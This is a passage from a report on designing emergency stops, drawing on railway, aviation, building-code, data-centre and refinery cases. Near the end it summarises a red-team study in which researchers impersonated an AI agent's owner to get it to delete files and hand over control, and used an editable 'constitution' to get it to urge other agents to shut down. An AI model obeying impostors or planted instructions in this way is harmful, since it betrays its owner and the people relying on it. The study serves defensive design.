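Two protections that should have responded to the loss of air or power did nothing. The brake pipe lost about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger the brakes on the cars. In a later test on a single car, investigators let 80 pounds per square inch leak away over 75 minutes, and the car's brakes never engaged.

The second protection was electrical. On most locomotives, switching off the power makes a safety device apply the brakes along the whole train. On this one, a previous owner had wired the device straight to the battery, so it stayed on when the firefighters opened the breakers. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Laboratory Report LP233/2013* shows that when investigators cut the power on three of the train's locomotives, only one braked. No regulation required the device to apply the brakes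 when the power was cut, so shop inspections did not have to check that it did. A designer who relies on loss of power to reach a safe state needs to test it by cutting the power, and to repeat the test after any rewiring.

Even a full application of the air brakes would have held the train only temporarily. In earlier runaways that the Board investigated, air brakes leaked off after about seven hours in one case and about one hour in another. Mechanical hand brakes do not depend on air. The Board concluded that the train needed between 17 and 26 of them, but the company's minimum was nine. In a timed trial, shutting down four locomotives and setting seven hand brakes took 9 minutes 20 seconds, and doing the same with 18 took 17 minutes 20 seconds. The engineer would have needed roughly eight more minutes to leave the train in a state that might have lasted until morning.

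The Board counted 18 causes and contributing factors, including a poor engine repair and weak supervision, but the fuel cut-off matters most for the design of a stop. The firefighters had no reason to know that the engine was holding the train. The track foreman the railway sent to meet them had no background in operating locomotives. The traffic controller on the telephone was a qualified engineer who had parked trains at Nantes himself, but he was in an office in Farnham, more than 100 miles away by rail. An instruction beside the cut-off to set more hand brakes or start another locomotive would have given the people at the train the knowledge they lacked.

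The same mistake nearly caused more harm that night. The locomotives broke away from the derailed cars and came to rest on an uphill slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, with no air left in their brakes, the front locomotives rolled back towards the fire and struck the others. Railway officials then tightened the hand brakes.

Afterwards the Transportation Safety Board of Canada called for extra physical defences against runaway trains. *TSB Recommendation R14-04* lists one possible defence, an electronically controlled brake that applies itself when brake-pipe pressure gets low, however gradually it falls. The main investigation report puts the trigger at 50 pounds per square inch. According to the recorded figures, the pressure at Nantes fell below that level about a quarter of an hour before the train moved.

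### What to settle before anyone presses the button

A designer has to specify what stops and in what order, what stays on, and who may restart the system and on what evidence. ISO's default is that each emergency stop button stops the whole machine. It allows smaller zones where a complete halt would add hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, provided that people can tell which button covers which zone. Where machines work together, the EU regulation requires the stop to also halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

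Some things that should stay on during a stop are easy to miss because they look like part of the hazard. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece with an electromagnet. If the stop cuts the chuck's power while the workpiece is still spinning, the workpiece can fly off. At Nantes, the thing that looked like part of the hazard was a burning engine. An AI agent halted partway through moving a company's files may also need something to stay on.

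Restarting usually calls for stronger evidence than stopping. If a 0.5% chance of danger is enough to justify a stop, as in the earlier example, and the harms from stopping and from continuing to run have not changed, an operator should restart only when at least 99.5% sure that the danger has gone. A long halt makes further waiting more harmful, which lowers the certainty required, but it also increases the pressure to restart early, which is a reason to set the conditions for restarting beforehand. For self-driving machinery, the EU regulation lets a remote supervisor restart a machine only if the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working.

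The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Perez includes among stops ordered by public agencies, involved all four decisions. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. On 13 March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the two flights. The order let planes already in the air land. It also allowed for flights without passengers, so that airlines could move aircraft to storage and Boeing could test repairs.

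That evidence took days to gather, while the evidence for a return took 20 months. When the FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, it required new software that compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, retrain pilots and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, had flown the revised aircraft that September. His flight may have reassured the public, but one uneventful flight reveals little about a fault that appears only when a sensor fails. The software changes and the tests with simulated failures were much better evidence of safety.

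The FAA also changed who could approve a return. It had previously delegated much of the final sign-off work on newly built 737 MAXs to Boeing, but now kept the sign-off on each one for itself. Other countries made their own decisions. European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines, among the first to ground it, did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

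In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and began letting them return less than three weeks later, after airlines had inspected the panels and corrected any defects. A shorter halt made sense because mechanics could see and fix this fault on each aircraft, whereas the MCAS fault was in the design. The 2020 conditions had addressed the cause of the two crashes, but neither they nor the FAA's own sign-off on new aircraft had caught the missing bolts.

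## Guarding the control without slowing a genuine user

A barrier slows rescuers as well as pranksters, so it is worth considering only if a needless stop would still do real damage after the designer has made stopping as gentle as possible. How much the barrier hinders a frightened person depends much less on the seconds it adds than on whether they can get past it without training.

### Shrouds on machinery

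Under the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, designers should prevent accidental presses by choosing a better location for the button wherever practicable. They should add a shroud around it only if one is necessary and other measures are not practicable. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a switch manufacturer, reproduces the clause and notes that the standard did not permit such guards before 2015. Measures against accidental presses must not make it harder to press the button deliberately.

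A better location can be hard to find because the standard also requires emergency stops at most operator stations. Its examples of other suitable places include entrances and loading zones, where elbows and trolleys often pass. Designers can also adjust the height, since ISO recommends mounting hand-operated stops between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. A button at 1.5 metres is above most hips, trolleys and toddlers, but a person in a wheelchair or lying on the floor may not be able to reach it. Construction machinery and mobile machines may have nowhere to put a button where it won't be bumped, and the European Commission describes emergency stops on them that are protected against accidental activation or damage.

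The clause covers only unintended presses, and a shroud does not stop pranksters from pressing the button. This gap is tolerable in a factory, where most people near the button are staff who could lose their jobs over a prank, but less so in a shop.

### Delayed-exit doors

A shop's emergency exit must open for anyone fleeing, but a thief may want to use it too. US building codes allow a compromise called a delayed-egress lock, which holds the door shut for a fixed time after someone pushes it. According to iDigHardware, a website about door hardware, these locks are usually meant to deter theft or keep patients and small children from wandering out.

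Under New York City's code, as American Legal Publishing reproduces it, a push of 15 pounds of force starts an irreversible process that must free the door within 15 seconds. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *2020 fire code Section 1010 Doors* has the same figures and adds that the push need last no more than one second. Locksmith Ledger's *Problem Solver* reports that the International Building Code, a model for many state and city codes, has allowed up to three seconds of pushing since 2015, and that local officials may approve a 30-second delay. An alarm must sound, and the door must carry a sign. An MHCEA presentation on door locks gives the wording as "Push until alarm sounds. Door can be opened in 15 seconds."

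During the 15-second delay, a guard can walk about 22 metres or run about 60, and the alarm shows which way to go. A frightened person has to wait those 15 seconds but needs no code, key or permission. The countdown is irreversible, so letting go of the door does not cancel it, and people arriving behind do not restart it.

The lock must also release at once when there is separate evidence of a fire, from the sprinklers or the automatic fire detection system, or when it loses power. New York's wording covers only automatic systems, presumably because a thief could otherwise cancel the delay by pulling a fire alarm. According to iDigHardware (2026), the codes of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) are more specific and require the lock to release when the sprinklers operate, or after no more than one heat detector or two smoke detectors have been triggered.

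Neither set of codes directly settles whether a backup battery may keep the lock working through a power cut, so local officials have to decide. A battery would stop thieves from defeating the delay by cutting the power, but it would also stop a power cut from releasing the lock, which people may need if the detectors fail in a fire.

If every detector fails, the door still opens after 15 seconds. Some health-care units use a stricter lock that keeps the door shut until an alarm, a power failure or a remote signal releases it, and staff must be able to unlock it in an evacuation. A patient behind that lock has no way out if the detectors and the staff both miss them. The fixed limit is therefore the most valuable part of the delayed exit. However, 15 seconds may be far too long in an emergency that no fire detector can sense, such as an armed attack.

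### Keyless ignition

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES 350 on loan to its driver ran off the end of Highway 125 near San Diego at very high speed, killing four people. The wrong floor mat had apparently trapped the accelerator pedal. The car had a start/stop button instead of a key. The button cut the engine immediately when the car was stationary, but the driver had to hold it down for up to three seconds when the car was moving, and nothing on the dashboard explained this. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposal from the US road-safety regulator, describes the crash. The driver had served 19 years with the California Highway Patrol, so inexperience probably doesn't explain it. The investigator named excessive speed as the cause and listed the button among "other significant factors".

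An earlier crash is better evidence about the button itself. In July 2007 a runaway Toyota Camry in California hit another car and killed the other driver. The Camry's driver, who did not know he had to hold the power button down, told investigators he had pushed it several times.

NASA engineers who studied runaway Toyotas for NHTSA explained that in an emergency, people fall back on the action they have practised, a short push, which fails however many times they repeat it. Manufacturers had added the delay so that a driver who brushed the button while reaching for something else would not lose the engine in traffic. This works because a knock rarely lasts three seconds. But at 70 miles an hour, a driver who knows about the hold travels another 94 metres before it takes effect, and one who doesn't may be unable to shut off the engine with the button at all. The exit door has a much longer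 delay but causes less confusion, because pushing it sets off an alarm and the sign explains the wait.

In December 2011, NHTSA proposed that every push-button stop should require a half-second hold, whether the car was moving or parked, and that the engine should shut off within about a second. Drivers would then practise the emergency action each time they parked. Half a second was the shortest hold in the range of 0.5 to 2 seconds recommended by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). NHTSA believed it was long enough to filter out accidental knocks and short enough for drivers to tolerate, and asked for data comparing the danger of an accidental shutdown with the danger of being unable to shut the car down. Its evidence for the problem was a few crash investigations and a collection of owners' complaints. It acknowledged that the complaints were not a random sample and that most had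 not been investigated.

The SAE recommendation also had the engine stop after two or three presses in a row. NHTSA left that out, reasoning that drivers used to a half-second hold would have no reason to tap repeatedly. This seems an unnecessary risk. NHTSA did not regulate how long drivers had to press the button to start the engine, and some cars started with a 60-millisecond tap, so their drivers would get used to both tapping and holding the same button. Someone in a borrowed car might also tap in a panic. People seldom knock a button three times in a row by accident, so accepting repeated taps as well would have caused few unintended stops.

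Some manufacturers' cars shifted into neutral when the driver pressed the button while moving, which cut the drive to the wheels but kept power for steering and brakes. NHTSA tentatively rejected this because drivers might think the stop had failed if the engine kept running. It also considered requiring a separate red kill switch in plain view, as it does on motorcycles, but it could not determine whether drivers would find one easier to use in an emergency, and a new switch would have added expense.

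The rule was still unfinished in December 2024, by which time it had also come to cover automatic shut-off for cars left idling. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) said a supplementary proposal was due in summer 2025. In November 2025, ten senators complained in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025) that the proposal had not appeared. NHTSA has meanwhile turned to another control that people may fail to work in a hurry. Walford (2026), in *NHTSA*, reports that the agency plans to require all new vehicles to have a "robust and obvious" way out, after scrutiny of Tesla's electronic door handles.

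### Power-off buttons in data centres

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that cuts the electricity to protect people from electrocution and make the room safer for firefighters. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* describes accidental presses as historically a major cause of data-centre outages, usually because somebody mistook the button for a door release. A shroud would not prevent this mistake, since the person means to press the button. TechTarget recommends a clear lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm. People do not expect to lift a cover to open a door, so it gives them a moment to notice their error.

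An emergency button without a cover can cause serious disruption, as it did on New York's subway in 2021. At 8:25 p.m. on 29 August, power to the subway's control centre dipped for some milliseconds. At 9:06, somebody activated the emergency button on a power distribution unit and everything connected to the unit lost power, according to Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*. Newsday reported that the outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains, about half of those running. Many riders climbed out and walked along the tracks, so crews had to search the tunnels, which prolonged the shutdown.

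Engineers hired by the state inferred from equipment logs and the manufacturer's assessment that someone had pressed the button. In *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, Donelan (2021) quotes their finding that manual activation was the "most likely cause", and that the button had no protective cover at the time or during their investigation. Most accounts treat the press as an accident, but Bloomberg noted that nobody had identified the worker. Someone could have bumped the button with an elbow, or pressed it deliberately while trying to fix the equipment that had failed 41 minutes earlier. A cover would probably have prevented a bump and might have made someone attempting a repair think before pressing. Mass Transit says poorly organised maintenance delayed the recovery, which a cover could not have shortened. A faster restart would have reduced the damage whether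 the press was accidental or deliberate.

Buyers can also end up with the wrong kind of cover. In *Famous operational issues*, a discussion among network engineers, Finch (2021) describes two products sold under the same name. One prevents accidental presses, while the other locks a pressed button down so that nobody restores the power before the room is safe. After a series of accidental presses, Finch's colleagues fitted a cover, then discovered it was the locking kind. Anyone buying a cover should test it with a bump as well as a deliberate press.

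Instructions can slow people down as much as a cover. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room with a covered button at each exit. Its rules tell people to contact staff in the adjacent hallway first and press the button only if no staff are available. That makes sense when someone smells overheating, but if a colleague is touching a live cable, looking for staff could delay cutting the power until it is too late to help. The rules need an exception for immediate danger to life.

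Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, a security control for computer facilities, calls for protection against both accidental and "unauthorized" activation, but only for systems in its highest category. An organisation could use a keypad to prevent unauthorized activation, but a visitor without the code then couldn't cut the power to save someone from electrocution. Supervising who enters the room is a safer way to meet the requirement.

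### Fire-alarm pull stations

A pull station is the handle on a wall that sets off a building's fire alarm. Schools and other places with frequent pranks often put a hinged plastic cover over it, with a small sounder inside. Lifting the cover sets off the sounder, but the building's alarm stays silent until somebody pulls the handle.

The cover slows a genuine user by perhaps a second or two, and the noise does no harm if there is a fire. It draws attention to a prankster before the prank has succeeded. This deterrent depends on somebody being near enough to hear and willing to look, so it is weaker in an empty corridor at night. A frightened person may also mistake the noise for the fire alarm and run without pulling the handle, so the label on the cover has to make clear that there is a second step.

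A building owner can measure whether such covers work. To show by the usual statistical standards that a cover had halved false alarms, the owner would need about 45 false alarms before it was fitted and 23 in an equal period afterwards. If the building had 20 a year before the cover, each period would last a little over two years. But people tend to buy covers after an unusually bad run of pranks, and the next year would probably be quieter anyway. An organisation with many buildings can avoid mistaking that drop for the cover's effect by choosing at random which buildings get covers first. Without such counts, the case for a sounding cover is only that its mechanism is plausible.

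### New York's street alarm boxes

Street alarm boxes let anyone on the pavement call the fire department. In 2010 New York City wanted to deactivate its 15,000 boxes. Insurance Journal (2011) reported the city's reasons: 85% of box calls were false alarms, mobile phones had greatly reduced the use of the boxes, and deactivating them would save 6 million dollars (400 dollars a box) in the first fiscal year.

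Even if 85% of calls are false, the threshold *S* / (*S* + *L*) means a call is still worth answering if a missed emergency is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a wasted trip. The 85% figure may also be a poor measure of pranks. Suppose the boxes once carried 1,000 false calls and 1,000 genuine ones a year, and mobile phones then replaced 820 of the genuine calls. The false share would rise from 50% to about 85% with no increase in pranks. The remaining genuine calls would come disproportionately from people who could not use a phone.

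Deaf New Yorkers had made that argument in court since 1995, when the Civic Association of the Deaf sued over an earlier plan to remove the boxes. The court held in 1996 that the plan violated disability law. It barred the city from removing the boxes or replacing them with alternatives "not accessible to the deaf" (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2011). The city could apply to lift the order if it showed that deaf people had another adequate way to report fires (Claims Journal, 2010).

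One type of box had a lever that sent an alarm without any conversation, and the other had a button that connected the caller to a dispatcher. Talking to the caller presumably weeds out some pranks, but a deaf caller may be unable to answer. Courthouse News reports that a 1997 court order made the city put separate police and fire buttons on each box, which lets a caller choose a service without speaking.

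In 2011 New York City proposed replacing its street alarm boxes with public pay phones, on which deaf callers would tap a code. Judge Robert Sweet refused in August to lift the injunction requiring the boxes, because pay phones were unreliable. Disability Law's *SDNY Refuses to Vacate Injunction Requiring FDNY to Maintain Street Alarm Boxes* (2011) reports that he refused again in November. The proposal would also have required deaf people to remember the code during a fire.

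### Rules for choosing a barrier

The barriers differ in which needless stops they prevent and in what they demand of someone who has never used them.

| Barrier | What it mainly stops | What it costs a frightened user |
|---|---|---|
| Shroud | Knocks | Almost nothing, if the hand fits |
| Lift-up cover | Knocks and some mistaken presses | One extra movement |
| Cover with a sounder | The same, and pranks when someone is near | One extra movement, and possible confusion with the real alarm |
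| Delayed exit | Theft and wandering | Up to 15 seconds, or 30 with approval; nothing once a detector responds |
| Unexplained three-second hold | Knocks | Possibly the whole stop |
| Conversation with a dispatcher | Probably some pranks | Possibly the whole call, for a deaf person |

The best-supported rule is that a barrier should let through a user who does not know it is there. The Camry driver's account, the owners' complaints and NASA's analysis all support it, though none gives a rate of failure. So if one control serves both everyday and emergency use, the emergency action should be the same as the everyday one. The exact length of the press is a judgement, and so, apparently, is the length of the push that starts an exit door's timer, since the NFPA and the International Building Code long disagreed on whether it should be one second or three.

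Sounding an alarm is usually better than requiring a code or key, which a visitor will not have. The evidence for this is mainly the reasoning behind delayed exits and alarm covers, so a designer who uses an alarm should count needless stops before and after adding it. The rule against requiring an ability that some users lack has stronger support, because it rests on a court's findings and needs no statistics to justify it.

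A sensor can remove the barrier when it detects an emergency, and the time this saves depends on how often the sensor works. If fire detectors catch nine in ten of the emergencies at a delayed exit, the average wait falls from 15 seconds to 1.5, but one person in ten still waits the full 15. The sensor has to be independent of the person at the control and hard for a prankster to trigger. The designer should set the maximum delay as if there were no sensor, because anyone whose emergency it misses will have to wait that long.

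## Deciding who may stop and how many must agree

A k-of-n rule extends two-person approval to larger groups by requiring at least k of n authorised people to agree before a stop takes effect. An escalator's stop button follows a one-of-n rule, where n is the number of people within reach. A designer who wants a stricter rule can estimate how it would affect missed stops and misuse.

### The arithmetic

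Suppose three people are authorized to stop a plant. In an emergency, each acts with probability 0.8. When tempted to misuse the stop, each tries to do so with probability 0.01. Assume for now that they decide independently. Under a two-of-three rule, the stop works in an emergency if all three act (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total probability of 0.896. Replacing 0.8 with 0.01 and 0.2 with 0.99 gives the probability that misuse succeeds.

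| Rule | Real emergencies stopped | Misuse that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 80% | 1% |
| One-of-three | 99.2% | 2.97% |
| Two-of-two | 64% | 0.01% |
| Two-of-three | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| Three-of-three | 51.2% | 0.0001% |
| Two-of-five | 99.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three people to agree resists misuse better than relying on one person and is more likely to work in a crisis, which explains much of its appeal. Requiring two of five even beats requiring one of three on both measures, but it means training two more people, whom an attacker could also bribe or impersonate.

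Moving from a one-of-three rule to a two-of-three rule raises the share of missed emergencies by 9.6 percentage points and cuts the rate of successful misuse by 2.9 points. If a missed stop costs 10 million dollars and there are 100 occasions that tempt someone to misuse the override for every emergency, the stricter rule is cheaper only when a needless stop costs more than about 330,000 dollars.

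Voting also works badly among people who seldom act. If each of three people acts with probability 0.5, requiring two of them to agree stops no more emergencies than relying on one person. At a probability of 0.3, requiring two stops only 21.6% of emergencies, while letting any one of the three act alone stops 65.7%. A voting rule therefore suits trained staff on duty much better than passers-by.

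Agreement also takes time. Suppose three people respond independently, each after an exponentially distributed time that averages one minute. The first response then comes after 20 seconds on average, the second after 50 and the third after 110. Waiting 50 seconds for a second response may be acceptable for a chemical reactor but too slow for an escalator that has caught someone's scarf.

### Voting among sensors

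Engineers use the same arithmetic for automatic shutdowns. A reactor might have three pressure gauges and shut down when any two read too high, which engineers write as "2oo3". If one gauge sticks at a normal reading, the other two can still trigger the shutdown, and a single gauge that falsely reads high can't trigger it alone.

According to the trade magazine PTQ (2024), two-of-three voting significantly reduces both failures to shut down and needless shutdowns. It is no better than one-of-two at preventing failures to shut down, or than two-of-two at preventing needless shutdowns. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, describes a hypothetical manager who prefers two-of-two because it is cheap and seldom causes needless shutdowns. The manager may not know that two-of-two is twice as likely as a single device to fail in an emergency, because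 either sensor can block the shutdown.

IEC 61511, the standard for safety shutdown systems in the process industries, requires designers to specify a rate for needless shutdowns. But Ye observes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers are often preoccupied with failures to shut down when needed and unfamiliar with that rate. Designers of human approval rules may have the opposite bias and neglect failures to stop, because they usually add approvers to prevent misuse.

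Voting's success with sensors is a poor reason to require it of people, because it helps much less when each voter often fails. Two-of-three voting would cut a sensor failure rate of one in 100 to about one in 3,400, but if each person fails to act one time in five, the group would still fail about one time in ten.

### Shared errors, collusion and waiting

All these figures assume independence. The reactor's alarm and automatic shutdown were not independent because they shared a sensor. Even separate gauges may fail together if one technician miscalibrates them all. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of failures reported in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, warns that such shared causes can reduce the benefit of redundancy. The study found that shared causes account for a larger share of failures than many data sources suggest.

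People share causes of failure too. They may read the same faulty display, or the same manager may have told them to ignore the alarm. Suppose that a shared cause prevents all three people from acting in 10% of emergencies. In the rest they act independently, often enough that each still acts in 80% of all emergencies. One-of-three then stops 89.9% of emergencies instead of 99.2%, and two-of-three stops 86.9% instead of 89.6%. Three-of-three improves from 51.2% to 63.2%, because people who fail together also tend to act together. Adding more people can't raise any of these figures above 90%, but giving one of them a separate source of information might.

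Collusion similarly weakens protection against misuse. Suppose anyone who wants to misuse the stop asks both colleagues for help, and each colleague agrees with probability 0.1. Under a two-of-three rule, successful misuse rises from 0.03% to about 0.6%. Someone who has learned a colleague's password can supply the second approval without asking. Choosing approvers from different teams should make both collusion and shared mistakes less likely, though the approvers may take longer to reach one another.

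A larger group can also make each member less likely to act, because each waits for the others. A one-of-three group is still more likely to act than one person who acts 80% of the time, as long as each of the three acts at least 42% of the time. For two-of-three the limit is 71%, so a fairly small drop in willingness, from 80% to 71%, cancels its advantage. How far willingness drops is a question for research on bystanders, but a designer can limit the problem by naming one person who must act first and making the others backups.

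### Recommending and ordering a shutdown

An organisation can use many people's knowledge without requiring them all to agree. California's safety rule for oil refineries, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, lets every employee, including those who work for contractors, recommend a shutdown. The recommendation goes to the operator in charge of the unit, who has the authority to shut it down partly or completely. Employees may also refuse any task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury.

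Suppose, for illustration, that the operator recognises 80% of emergencies unaided. In half of the others a worker speaks up, and the operator agrees four times in five. The unit then shuts down in 88% of emergencies, compared with 64% if a worker and the operator each acted 80% of the time and both had to agree. A worker who wants to misuse the shutdown still has to convince the operator. It also makes sense to let only qualified people order a shutdown, because a badly ordered one can cause an accident, as with the reactor that needed its cooling.

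The employer must document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown, so a reviewer can compare the two lists to find recommendations that operators refused. The rule does not explicitly require operators to record their reasons for refusing. It is stricter about written hazard reports, which workers may submit anonymously and which the employer must answer in writing within 30 days. A refinery would benefit from recording reasons for refusals too, because a refused recommendation followed by an accident is one of the few missed shutdowns that leave a clear record. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, public comment on amendments to the rule ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so a refinery should check the current text.

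This arrangement depends on the operator in charge being alert and well-intentioned. Airlines relied on a similar assumption about whoever was inside a locked cockpit.

### The Germanwings cockpit door

*Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by the French air-accident investigation agency BEA, describes the crash of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The captain left the cockpit during the cruise. Within 30 seconds the co-pilot had changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest it accepts. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

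After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On this aircraft, a crew member requested entry by typing a code on a keypad outside the cockpit, which sounded a buzzer inside for one second. The pilots could check a camera image, then hold a switch at UNLOCK or move it to LOCK. If they did nothing, the door stayed locked.

A second code was for emergencies, such as when the pilots might be unconscious. It sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds, unless somebody inside used the switch first. Setting the switch to LOCK kept the door shut and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and a pilot could renew the lock any number of times.

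The design distinguishes well between a hijacking and a medical emergency, since a conscious pilot can keep out a hijacker who has forced the code out of the crew, and a colleague can still get in if the pilot is unconscious. But whoever is in the cockpit has the final decision. The co-pilot kept the door locked while the cockpit recorder picked up the buzzer, about six and a half minutes before the crash, and then calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door.

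BEA concluded that regulators had "not fully considered" a threat from inside the cockpit. There had been a sign of one on the outbound flight that morning, when the co-pilot repeatedly selected an altitude of 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit. Controllers had ordered a descent at the time, and he corrected the setting before the captain returned. The aircraft transmitted the selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it, so nobody on the ground could notice.

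BEA considered several ways to let a pilot back in against the wishes of the person inside, including a fingerprint reader for the crew and a key that a departing pilot would carry. Either might have admitted the captain, but a hijacker could perhaps have forced him to use it. Moving the reinforced door behind the lavatory would have let pilots use the lavatory without leaving the secure area, at extra cost. BEA judged hijackers the greater danger and recommended no change to the door. Its recommendations mostly concerned medical checks, confidentiality and support for pilots, because the co-pilot had been seriously ill and neither he nor his doctors had told the airline or the authorities.

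### The two-person cockpit rule

Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot left, a cabin crew member usually came in. Either person could open the door without the other's agreement, so this was a one-of-two rule for letting help in.

The BEA thought that the second person could let a locked-out pilot back in and that another person's presence alone might deter someone from suicide. It also pointed out that a second person may not be enough. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately flew it into the ground, and the co-pilot beside him was unable to prevent it. Each additional person admitted to the cockpit might also misuse the access.

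In November 2015 a German task force set up under the country's aviation association concluded that the two-person cockpit rule increased safety. EASA softened its advice in July 2016 and left the decision to each airline. In April 2017 the same German association announced that airlines were dropping the rule because an evaluation had found no gain in security. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports the association's reasons: opening the door more often would help attackers, cabin crew would be missing from the cabin, and there had been 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four pilot suicides.

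That comparison is weak support for the decision. It counts past attacks of each kind, but the airlines needed to know how many attacks the rule would cause and how many it would prevent. Most of the period also predates reinforced doors. EASA's task force had reported in 2015 that many airlines had long used the rule, and that neither it nor the US regulator knew of any incident that a cabin crew member had caused in the cockpit. The absence of reports is limited evidence because attacks are so rare, but it at least concerns the rule's effect.

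The comparison also left out illness. In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville fainted while the captain was in the lavatory. There were 205 people on board, and the autopilot kept the aircraft stable even though the co-pilot unintentionally operated some controls (Stambaugh, *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*, 2025). Lufthansa had once required a cabin crew member to be present when a pilot left the cockpit, but had since changed the procedure (AirlineGeeks, *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision*, 2025). The captain entered the emergency code, and the co-pilot opened the door from inside before the timer ran out (AeroInside, *Lufthansa A321 near Madrid on Feb 17th 2024*). If he had stayed unconscious, the door would have unlocked by itself. A second person in the cockpit could have raised the alarm about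 ten minutes earlier.

EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (18 May 2026) reinstated the two-person recommendation. Its stated aim is to prevent a loss of control if a lone pilot is incapacitated. EASA now judges that the risks the policy has introduced do not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. It cites experience in countries that require the policy, including the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that adopted it voluntarily.

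The second person's duties are to operate the door, prevent interference with the controls and raise the alarm. Cabin crew need training and more than a year's experience for the task, and EASA advises against using senior cabin crew because they may be needed in the cabin. The recommendation is not binding, and it exempts flights with fewer than two cabin crew and cockpits without a spare seat. An airline may also do without the second person if it can show that this is equally safe.

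### Checking who sent a stop command

Members of a flight crew can recognise one another on a camera, but a remote machine or an AI agent receives a stop command as a message. The command therefore needs authentication, a check that the sender is who they claim to be.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the impersonated-owner case that Perez cites. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts and access to files and the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris. A researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and made privileged requests in a channel where Ash had already refused them. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused again.

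The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, so it accepted the impostor as Chris, deleted its files and handed over control. It is less clear how far the shutdown went. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that Ash complied with the shutdown request, but in their screenshot caption they describe it only as beginning to prepare the shutdown. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so a few failed attacks don't prove that a system is safe.

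Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. A better model might have been more suspicious, but it still could not have reliably told the impostor from the owner by display name. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions. That would have defeated this trick on Discord, but it would not help if somebody stole the owner's account, and other services may have no such number. Shapira and colleagues argue that agents in general need cryptographic or multi-factor authentication.

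In a typical cryptographic scheme, the sender's device combines the command with a secret key to produce a code that nobody without the key can forge. The receiver checks the code before acting. The command should name the machine it is meant for and carry a time or serial number. Otherwise, an eavesdropper could record a genuine stop command and resend it a month later.

Even a valid code only shows that the right key produced the message. In another of the experiments, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a "Security Test Day" to it, and Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down. If those agents had trusted commands from Ash's account, authentication would have confirmed that the message came from Ash but not shown that the researcher was behind it. An agent that can receive instructions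 from strangers should therefore need its owner's approval to order a stop.

An attacker may also target the stop mechanism itself. In 2017, intruders in the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia planted malware, later named Triton, in the plant's safety controllers, the computers that shut it down when readings become dangerous. The intruders could then have halted the plant at will or kept it running through an emergency. A mistake in the malware apparently made the controllers shut the plant down, and engineers looking for the cause discovered the intrusion.

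The controllers used two-of-three voting among their processors, which protects against one broken processor but does little against an intruder who can load the same program onto all three. A physical key switch could have blocked the reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Altering a shutdown should therefore require stronger authentication than triggering one. A worker who sees a leak should be able to stop the plant quickly, but changing or disabling the shutdown should require turning a key on site and getting a colleague's approval.

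### Verifying a caller when the usual system is down

Authentication can prevent a necessary stop. If all authorised people log in through one server, an outage locks them all out, and authorising more people does not help. An emergency may well cause that outage, so a remote stop needs a second way to verify the people requesting it, one that would not fail for the same reasons as the first.

| Method | What it needs during the emergency | Main weakness |
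|---|---|---|
| Central login | Network and server | One failure locks everyone out |
| Calling back on a number kept on file | A working phone line at both ends | A stolen phone or redirected number |
| Agreed password, spoken | Any voice link | Anyone who overhears it can use it again |
| Printed single-use codes | Any voice link, and the printed list | Theft or copying; the list may be in a locked office |
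| Device that generates codes | The device, and reasonably accurate clocks | Loss, or an impostor who talks the holder into reading out a code |
| Switch in a locked room | Somebody on site with access | Anyone who gets into the room can use it |

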